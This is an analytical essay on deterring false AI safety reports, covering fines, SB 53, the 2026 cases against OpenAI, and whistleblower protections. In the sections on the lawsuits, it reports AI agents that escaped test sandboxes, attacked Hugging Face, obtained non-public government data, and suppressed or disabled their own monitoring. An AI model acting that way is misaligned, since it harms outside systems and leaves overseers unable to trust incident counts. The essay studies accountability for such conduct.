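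Suppose, for illustration, that fraud emerges at nine of every hundred former Andersen clients and at three of every hundred other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, at least six of every hundred other companies had undetected fraud, and the normal detection rate is at most three in nine. The rate could be lower because even the new auditors may have missed some fraud. The estimate of one-third is therefore an upper limit on detection, provided fraud was equally common in both groups. If it was more common among Andersen's clients, the method would underestimate the detection rate.

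Researchers conclude that, on average, about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year, about three times their previous estimate, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. The article also notes that other research has put the figure between 10 and 18 percent.

One-third is probably too optimistic for AI safety reports. The companies in the study had to follow common accounting rules and pay auditors to examine their accounts, and investors could profit from spotting trouble. There is no standard rule for calculating a refusal rate, and an outsider may not be able to recalculate it. Also, the study estimates the probability that fraud is detected, but the deterrence condition uses the probability that the company is penalized. If enforcers won a penalty in only a third of the cases they learned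 about, the probability of a penalty would be the 11 percent calculated earlier.

Some false claims may be easier to detect. Thousands of researchers and customers can test a public model, and journalists follow the leading developers more closely than most listed companies. An exaggerated score on a public benchmark may therefore be more likely to be exposed than a false entry in a company's accounts. A false statement in a confidential summary is much less likely to be exposed. Employees can make exposure more likely in both cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) counts them among the groups that most often expose fraud at large US companies.

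A fine also deters less when detection is slow. If the truth comes out after three years, the company has had the gain for three years and can pay the fine from revenue that has since grown.

### Do reputational losses fill the gap?

One argument that small fines are adequate is that the fine is a small part of what a dishonest company loses. Evidence from accounting fraud supports this. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 companies that the SEC targeted for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company. Reputational losses were more than 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties. The paper defines these losses as the expected fall in future cash flows, for example because customers buy less and lenders charge more.

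According to the University of Washington, for each dollar by which a company had falsely inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08. Of the extra loss, $0.36 was legal penalties and $2.71 was lost reputation (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

Using these averages, a lie that adds $1 to a company's value costs it $4.08 if it comes out, so the lie loses money on average when the chance of detection is above about 25 percent. The average accounting fraud would therefore make money for the company's owners if the chance of detection were 10 percent, but lose them money if it were one-third. Yet about one large listed company in ten seems to commit fraud. Managers may overestimate their chances of getting away with it, or they may gain personally from a lie that harms the company.

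Investors probably wouldn't punish a false safety figure as severely as false accounts. False accounts mislead investors about what their own shares are worth, whereas a false safety figure may mainly endanger strangers. In a 2005 paper, Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that when companies broke environmental rules, their market value fell by about the size of the legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to damaged reputation. Pollution resembles an AI safety failure in that most of the victims are neither customers nor shareholders.

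The market's behaviour in autumn 2026 suggests the same. Two large chip-stock funds fell by 2 to 3 percent on October 8, when investors learned that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion lower than reported, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, yet its shares sold above the expected price range and rose 17 percent on the first day. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had disclosed its incidents voluntarily, and investors would have learned more about its management from a cover-up. Nobody can observe what price the shares would have reached without the incidents, either.

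OpenAI's case shows how hard it is to isolate the cost of one piece of news. In November it raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $1.4 trillion. But Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) attributes the smaller round to investors' worries about the industry's spending on infrastructure, not to the revenue correction. The new valuation was still about 47 percent above the one from March.

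Customers could cost a company more than investors could. Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If an average-sized customer among those five left for a year, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate, or 3,400 times the SB 53 cap. Whether a customer would leave depends on which statement was false. A bank that connects a model to its own network has good reason to care about hidden break-ins, but less reason to care whether the model refuses to help with biological weapons, since the bank will never ask for that help.

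Staff may care more about such a lie. Nolan notes that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of lower morale and departures if employees come to feel that the company is not living up to its safety values. This could hurt a developer that competes for a small number of researchers, but only if the researchers learn of the lie. Like fines, reputational losses depend on the lie being discovered, so they make S larger without raising p.

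### Punishing people and stopping products

The people who make a company's decisions may pay almost none of its fine. For example, a manager with $20 million in Anthropic shares gains $200,000 on paper from a falsehood that raises the share price by 1 percent. If the company later pays a $1 million fine, the manager's share of that cost is about $12.

In 1993 the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that a company facing a large enough fine will discipline the employees who could cause it, which may make separate penalties for individuals unnecessary. But an employer can do little more than dismiss people and withhold their pay. When that is too mild to deter them, the state can add deterrence by punishing them directly. Gulf News reports that Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires. People who could comfortably retire have less to fear from dismissal.

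Prison is a stronger threat to a wealthy executive than a fine, which an employer or insurer might pay. Under US federal law, individuals can go to prison for knowingly lying to the government and for some securities fraud, while SB 53 provides no separate penalty for individuals. Personal liability also has a drawback, since careful people may refuse to sign a report whose contents they cannot check. Their refusal is useful if it forces the company to check the report, but the company may instead find a less careful person to sign.

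An order from a court or regulator can cost a company more than a fine. In the most extreme example above, the lie avoided a two-week delay. An order that took all the company's models off the market for 20 weeks would cost it $27 billion of its $70 billion in annual revenue, enough to deter the lie at a 10 percent detection probability. A narrower order would have to last longer. About 71 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from the United States, according to Protos. If the company in the example had the same U.S. share, a ban in the EU would have to last well over a year to cost it $27 billion, even if all its other revenue came from there. Judges and regulators would hesitate to impose either order, because both would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong.

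### Paying less for owning up

A company often discovers a false figure before anyone else does. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 how to encourage it to come forward without weakening deterrence. The state should fine a company that confesses about as much as the company would pay on average if it kept quiet.

Suppose the fine for a false report is $30 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent. A company that has lied and stays silent expects to lose $3 million, so it does better to confess if the fine for confessing is slightly less than that. The discount hardly makes lying more attractive, because a company deciding whether to lie still faces almost the same expected penalty. The state also saves the cost of an investigation, and officials get the correct figure sooner.

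This works only if the full fine is large enough. Under the SB 53 cap, the same rule would fine a developer that confesses just under $100,000. A developer could lie to avoid a delay, launch its model, confess the following month and keep most of the gain. Officials would get a corrected figure, but the discount would not deter the next lie.

SB 53 does not guarantee a lower fine for confessing. The good-faith exception already covers honest and reasonable mistakes, but a company that lied deliberately and later wants to correct the record has to choose between staying silent, with a small chance of a fine, and confessing in the hope that a court treats the violation as less severe. Even if one enforcer reduces the fine, customers, investors and other authorities can still sue, and the confession may give them the evidence they need.

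### When heavy sanctions reduce reporting

A $27 billion fine for false reports would also frighten honest companies. Suppose a developer publishes a figure in good faith, but there is a 1 percent chance that a court will wrongly find it misleading. The expected cost of publishing the figure would be $270 million with a $27 billion fine, compared with at most $10,000 under SB 53's $1 million cap.

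A company can avoid most of that cost by disclosing less. Its lawyers may replace "the model refused 94 percent of requests" with "the model refused most requests", which is harder to prove false and much less useful. They may also remove anything the law does not require. In its July report, Anthropic volunteered how many test runs it had searched, which later allowed readers to see how incomplete the first search had been. A company facing a ruinous fine for a wrong count might have written only that it had found "a small number" of incidents.

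If a rule punishes only knowing falsehoods, a developer can also reduce its risk by not running tests that might contradict its report. A rule against careless statements gives it less reason to skip those tests, but it can still reduce its risk by avoiding precise claims. A larger fine is meant to make up for a low chance of detection, but it also gives a developer that has already lied more reason to destroy evidence, which lowers that chance further.

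Lawmakers can limit these effects by specifying the figures a company must report and penalising missing answers about as heavily as false ones. A developer that must state its refusal rate in each tested language, with the number of requests, cannot simply say that its model refuses "most requests". This works only for figures that officials know to ask for. Companies volunteer much of what outsiders know about new kinds of failure, such as models breaking into real systems during a test, before any reporting form covers them.

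## Finding and proving a false statement: the cases of 2026

The detection probability in the deterrence condition combines several separate tasks. Before a court penalises a company for a false safety statement, an enforcer normally has to do five things:

1. Notice a statement that might be false.
2. Obtain the records that would settle the question, which are usually in the company's hands.
3. Show that the statement was false or misleading when the company made it.
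4. Show that it mattered. SB 53 requires the falsehood to be material, and the Unfair Competition Law asks whether the public was likely to be deceived.
5. Overcome the company's claim that it acted in good faith, where the law allows that defence.

An enforcer that has a 70 percent chance of succeeding at each of the five steps, given success at the one before, wins about 17 percent of its cases. Making success certain at one step would raise that to only 24 percent.

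In 2026 a watchdog group and several state prosecutors took on OpenAI. Their cases show where the work is easy and where it stalls.

### Comparing a promise with a published record

Broken public promises are the easiest to notice because anyone can compare the promise with the record. In February the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the case might become the first test of the law and could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines.

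OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment at that level, in case a model deceives its developers or hides what it can do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. In its safety report on the model, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do so. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

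Outsiders cannot tell from the disputed sentence what its drafters meant, but the Attorney General could demand their drafts and emails. The claim of ambiguity would look like an excuse if staff had planned the safeguards for every model at the High level until the release date came close. If early drafts mentioned long periods of autonomous work, the claim would be convincing. A company that answers a vague question from officials gets the benefit of the doubt, as in the *Migliaccio* case. Here the company wrote the vague text itself, so a court might be less forgiving.

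The September allegation left less room to argue about meaning. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company committed itself to assess each new model in four categories:

- cyber offense
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
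- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI is supposed to assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own mitigations. But OpenAI gave no tiers in the system cards (the safety reports that accompany a release) for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that companies may choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

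OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

This answer is fair for cybersecurity, since a reader who knows that Astra reached the highest level has the important fact, whatever the tier is called. It is a poor answer for loss of control. The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework does not include an assessment of that risk, so the older assessments could not replace the missing tier. Readers had most reason to look for this category because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July and attacked another company.

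The missing tiers may be omissions rather than false statements. SB 53 separately penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its framework or to publish a required summary of its risk assessments, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. An Attorney General who charged OpenAI with an omission would not have to prove that the company had made a materially false statement or acted in bad faith. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, and $12 million if each missing tier does.

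OpenAI's reply to the allegation might fall under the rule against false statements about compliance, which covers remarks to journalists. But the company said it was confident, which is an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about a share offering, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. A court that applied this reasoning to SB 53 would ask what OpenAI had checked before saying it was confident.

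The Midas Project needed only public documents for this work, so other groups can repeat it cheaply for every new model. But the method cannot detect a false internal number. Suppose OpenAI had published "loss of control: tier one" for Astra based on a test that its staff never ran. The system card would have been complete, and the Midas Project would have had nothing to report. Outsiders still cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them or never assigned them.

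### Obtaining the records

Prosecutors can demand records that a watchdog cannot see. In August 2026 the attorneys general of 15 states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI about its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. They demanded that the company preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a letter does not itself produce evidence, but if a company destroys records after receiving one, a court can impose sanctions, and jurors may infer that the records would have hurt the company's case.

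California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said at the time that the company would provide information about the incident and its response.

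On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI, partly over the quality of those answers. He alleges that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports his claim that the company withheld details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so.

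This dispute is hard to judge without the subpoenas and OpenAI's answers. Only about seven weeks passed between the September subpoena and the suit, and companies often hand over large numbers of documents in stages. They may also object to demands that are too broad or cover confidential advice from their lawyers. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details, which is a more serious charge than being slow.

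An official can ask a California judge to enforce an investigative subpoena. In a lawsuit, the state can also require OpenAI to answer written questions under oath and hand over documents, and the state's lawyers can question employees under oath. OpenAI can resist each demand, but then a judge decides. This process is slow, so the models in question may be obsolete before the state has read the logs.

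The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. The 15 states had demanded that OpenAI ensure employees do not suffer retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct.

### The count of more than 80

Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to his office, all of them during tests of its agents. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

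The figure of 80 cases is self-reported, and IBTimes UK cautions that these are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Depending on how OpenAI defines "loss of control", an agent that briefly reached the internet and one that stole data from a hospital could each count as one case. The figure also covers only cases OpenAI knows about, and Bonta's complaint about the "full universe" of incidents suggests he doubts whether he has heard about all of those.

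A few days earlier, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits had sued several AI developers, citing reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. The larger number does not show that OpenAI's count of 80 is false, because it covers several companies and includes cases still under investigation. A prosecutor who wanted to challenge OpenAI's figure would first have to establish what the company had been asked to count.

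Missing logs could make any such count too low. In October OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CyberScoop reports that METR and similar nonprofits have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If an agent switches off its monitor, the log may show nothing unusual. The company could then report a number that matches its records but is wrong, and an enforcer with every record would not find the error.

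### Are OpenAI's assurances false?

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how safely it tests its models. According to Bonta, the company claimed that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in sandboxes (secure environments) strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage, and kept these tests under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

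These are allegations, and some would be easier to prove than others. The claim of constant oversight looks easiest to disprove. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A claim to have "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to disprove, because experts can disagree about what is appropriate.

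The date of each statement matters too. If OpenAI called its sandboxes secure in 2025, an escape in July 2026 does not prove that the claim was misleading when the company made it. The state would need evidence that the weakness already existed, such as an earlier test report. The state could more easily challenge an assurance that OpenAI gave after its agents had begun to escape. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of this in the weeks before the attack. If staff ignored the signs, they knew something was wrong, but if they missed them, they may only have been careless. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't require the state to choose between these accounts, but a prosecutor under section 1001, the federal false-statement law, would have to show that someone knew.

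OpenAI could also argue that the statements did not matter to the people who heard them. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write letters probably did not choose it because of how OpenAI isolates its experimental models. Businesses that give OpenAI's agents access to their systems have more reason to care, as do the operators of other websites, who bear the risk of an escape. But a court may ask whether those operators relied on OpenAI's assurances at all. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the suit's objection to misleading statements "to consumers and the public", so the state appears to be basing its case on both audiences.

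OpenAI's public response does not address the individual statements. Pusateri complained that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major developers had found, and he pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. Escapes at other companies do not make OpenAI's assurances accurate, but they might help it argue that it acted reasonably, if nobody in the industry had understood how easily agents could escape. That argument is harder to make because, as Bonta notes, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

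### The legal claims and what the state wants

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that harms a whole community. It does not cite SB 53. That act could still be relevant, because violating it can support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, and a caption need not list every statute behind such a claim. But IBTimes UK does not mention SB 53 in its account of the two claims.

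One possible reason is that the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This fits the act's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody is known to have died or been injured. It does not fully explain the choice, because the act's rules against false statements apply even when no reportable incident has occurred.

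The state wants several things from the court:

- Orders that would make OpenAI change how it works. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* mentions monitoring systems and secure testing environments.
- Civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint names OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of them, the total would be $400,000.
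- The return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition.
- Disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profits from the unlawful conduct.

The penalties could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement once per reader, as in the Johnson & Johnson case. Disgorgement could also be expensive, but the state would have to link particular profits to the conduct, and OpenAI does not sell its test runs. OpenAI made a large loss in 2025, so its lawyers may argue that it has no profits to give up. The state could reply that cheaper and faster testing brought in revenue sooner.

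A court order on monitoring might do more for the accuracy of future reports than any of these payments, because OpenAI would have better records and a judge could punish it for failing to keep them.

No court has yet ruled on the claims. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, which covers Bonta's weekly newsletter of November 22, mentions no further step in the case. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's response was probably not due until mid-December.

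### How late incidents came to light

Hugging Face noticed the July attack on its own systems and told OpenAI, which announced the incident on July 21. Other cases took far longer to become public. According to the state, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Press reports about access to an Australian government health database appeared about three months later, on September 23. Anthropic's fourth incident was made public after about eight months. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed the wiki takeover.

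These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that discovery depends heavily on how well the victim can detect an intrusion. Hugging Face is a technology company that monitors its own servers, but the operators of a small wiki have no security team, and two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing. If an agent enters a poorly monitored system and leaves no damage, the intrusion may be visible only in the developer's transcripts.

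Late discovery also weakens the duty to report. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident, so a developer that rarely searches its transcripts will have fewer deadlines to meet than one that searches every night. Searching rarely can still break the law if the developer's framework promises regular searches, but developers write their own frameworks and may not include that promise.

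A company can make a false statement about when it discovered an incident. Suppose a monitoring tool flags an intrusion on March 1, an engineer reads the alert on March 10, and a manager confirms it on April 5. If the company reports on April 15, it is on time if discovery means the manager's confirmation, but more than two weeks late if it means the engineer's reading. An outsider who sees only the report cannot tell that there was an earlier date, but the engineer can, and so could an investigator with access to the company's messages.

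### OpenAI's proposals

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major developer to call for changes to the act. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

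A duty to monitor would help with two steps of proof. It would create records for an enforcer to obtain and make it harder for a company to say it had not known. But much depends on how a serious incident is defined. OpenAI's definition would cover conduct that "could" get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" makes this fairly broad, since a failed attempt might qualify, but the rest of the definition is narrower. The attack on Hugging Face and the access to non-public Australian data would probably count. Posting messages on a public wiki might not, because the pages are not confidential. An agent that disables OpenAI's own monitoring would not count because no third party is involved, even though this makes every later count of incidents less reliable.

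OpenAI has also created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals, Pusateri told the Associated Press. The company had cited the lack of any clear standard after the wiki incident, so a written definition is an improvement. It could make a false count easier to prove, because an enforcer could compare the count with OpenAI's own categories. But OpenAI still decides which cases fit those categories, and it can narrow them later unless a law requires the framework.

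### Penalties so far

By early December 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to have paid a penalty for a false statement about the safety of its models. Neither of the Midas Project's allegations had led to a reported penalty under SB 53. The European Commission had sent its first information requests but had not announced a fine.

Other claims are pending. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). At least eight states have sued over the chatbot's effects on its users, according to the Associated Press. These suits concern harm from a consumer product, so even if the states win, the judgments may not settle how courts should treat a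 false test result or a wrong incident count.

A closer precedent involves Pieces Technologies, a much smaller company in Dallas that sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software made serious errors by inventing information) of less than one in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. It agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures when it advertises them.

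## Whistleblowers: what the law protects and what the evidence shows

Employees can expose a false figure that no outsider would notice, such as a risk rating based on a test nobody ran. But they may keep quiet because they could lose their jobs and a lot of money by speaking up.

### California's two layers of protection

California's SB 53 gives special whistleblower rights to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Other employees rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which applies in every industry.

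A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report such a danger even if the company has broken no law. The general whistleblower law protects only reports of violations, so employees who aren't covered by SB 53 have much weaker protection if they report a catastrophic risk that doesn't involve one.

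Nobody knows yet how many people count as covered employees. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that a narrow reading would cover only part of the safety team, while a broad one could include everyone who works on information security, because theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. Neither layer of protection covers contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models in tests. Early drafts of the bill included contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

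Covered employees can be mistaken and still be protected, as long as they have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, which means facts that would lead a sensible person in the same job to the same suspicion. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Neither California law protects someone who goes straight to a journalist.

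Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. LawAI thinks other employees can most likely use the channel too, to report violations of law.

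An employee needs only good faith to use the reporting channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses her.

If a dispute reaches court, the employee must show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Suppose a developer dismisses ten people in April, including an employee who reported a false test result in March. The developer would have a good defence if it had already listed her for dismissal in February, but not if it drew up the list the week after her report.

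A covered employee can also ask a judge to stop the retaliation while the case continues. She only needs to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the order stays in force during an appeal. According to the copy of the act at AGORA, the judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

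The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, an amount that a company with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in about every five seconds. The employee's own lawsuit is a greater threat to the company because she can claim damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes SB 53 for lacking a proper set of remedies and a time limit of its own. This is less serious than it sounds because the act adds to remedies elsewhere in California law, but an employee has to read several statutes to find out which remedies and deadlines apply.

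The Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports every year from January 1, 2027. Until the first summary appears, the public has no official count of how many people have used the law.

### An engineer who sees a false compute figure

In the earlier example, a developer understated its training compute to a regulator. An engineer there who keeps the training clusters running and does no safety work is probably not a covered employee, though she could argue that she is if her job includes protecting the model weights.

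Employees not covered by SB 53's own whistleblower provisions may still be protected, because the act expressly preserves their right to report violations of it under the general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of state or federal law, and who take it to a government agency, their manager or someone at the company with authority to investigate.

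Because a false compute figure does not by itself violate SB 53, her protection depends on what the company did with it:

- If the company used the lower figure to stay outside the act, or to skip tests that its safety framework promised, it broke other provisions of SB 53. She can report that.
- If the figure appeared only in a blog post and changed none of the company's duties, she has to rely on another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law or securities law. Her case is then much weaker.
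- If the company gave the figure only to the European Commission, it may have broken EU law, but California's general law covers only violations of American law.

She is unlikely to know which of these is true, because the people who write the company's legal filings probably don't tell her. She needs enough facts to make a violation plausible, but she does not need to cite the right statute. A log of one training run with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would be strong evidence that the company is over the threshold. If her own cluster performed only 7 × 10^25 and a colleague said another cluster did "about the same", her suspicion would still be reasonable, but the company could dispute it more easily.

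This engineer is protected in the case that matters most for SB 53, where the figure determines whether the act applies, as long as she tells the right person.

### The federal bill

No U.S. federal law specifically protects people who report on AI safety. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill part of the gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

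Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the advocacy group AI Whistleblower Initiative, argue that the words about an appropriate response make the employee prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. If an employee warned that a model could escape its test environment, and the company installed a patch that didn't work, the company could still claim to have responded appropriately. A court would then have to judge the patch before deciding whether she had any protection.

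The bill would also exclude violations of state law. If the engineer's company lied about its compute in a mandatory federal survey, she could report a federal crime. If it lied only to avoid SB 53, she would have to show that the lie was connected with a danger to the public, or rely on California's law. Researchers at outside evaluation organisations face a similar gap in protection, because they work for the evaluator, not the developer whose results they check.

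An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. She could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. No contract or arbitration clause could take these rights away.

Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating that bill at the start of December, and Lau and colleagues describe a disputed measure on chip exports as the main addition under discussion. Like the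 FRONTIER Act, the whistleblower proposal will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### Reporting to the AI Office

The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports through a whistleblower channel that opened in November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. Informants can write in any official EU language, attach documents and receive replies through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the informant is. The AI Office's two complaints channels, by contrast, require people to identify themselves, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

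Protection against retaliation came later. The EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that member states implement through their own legislation, has covered reports about the AI Act since August 2, 2026, the date given in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true. If she shows that she reported it and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. In California, she would also have to show that her report contributed to the employer's action.

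The Directive also protects some people who go public. Normally, they must first have reported to the authorities and not seen appropriate action in time. They may skip that step if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or have little prospect of success. American law has no general equivalent for employees of private companies.

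These rights may not help most people at the leading developers. AIWI, the same advocacy group, says the protection depends on having a contract governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a training log proving that her company gave the Commission a false answer, but her employment contract is under California law, so in practice she would be relying on anonymity for protection.

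### Awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission

The laws described so far are meant to restore a whistleblower to her original position, but the SEC can leave her better off. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it pays her a *whistleblower award* of 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects if her original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. In May 2023, it announced an award of nearly $279 million to one person.

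An informant doesn't need to be an employee, and the company doesn't need to be publicly listed, but the informant must report a breach of securities law. A misstated refusal rate in a prospectus might qualify if investors would care about it, but the same misstatement in a confidential summary for California would not, because no investor read it.

Dodd-Frank also gives twice the lost pay to employees who suffer retaliation, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that they must have reported to the SEC first. An employee who tells only her manager would have to rely on the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That act protects employees of listed companies, and of their contractors, who report suspected fraud on shareholders, either internally or to the government. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed on Nasdaq.

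| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Breaches of SB 53; danger from a catastrophic risk | None |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of state or federal law | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees and contractors, current and former | AI-related violations of federal law; dangers to which the company has not responded appropriately; security lapses | None |
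| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, with limits for contracts outside EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | None required |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud on shareholders and related offences | None |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | Violations of securities law | 10–30% of the money collected |

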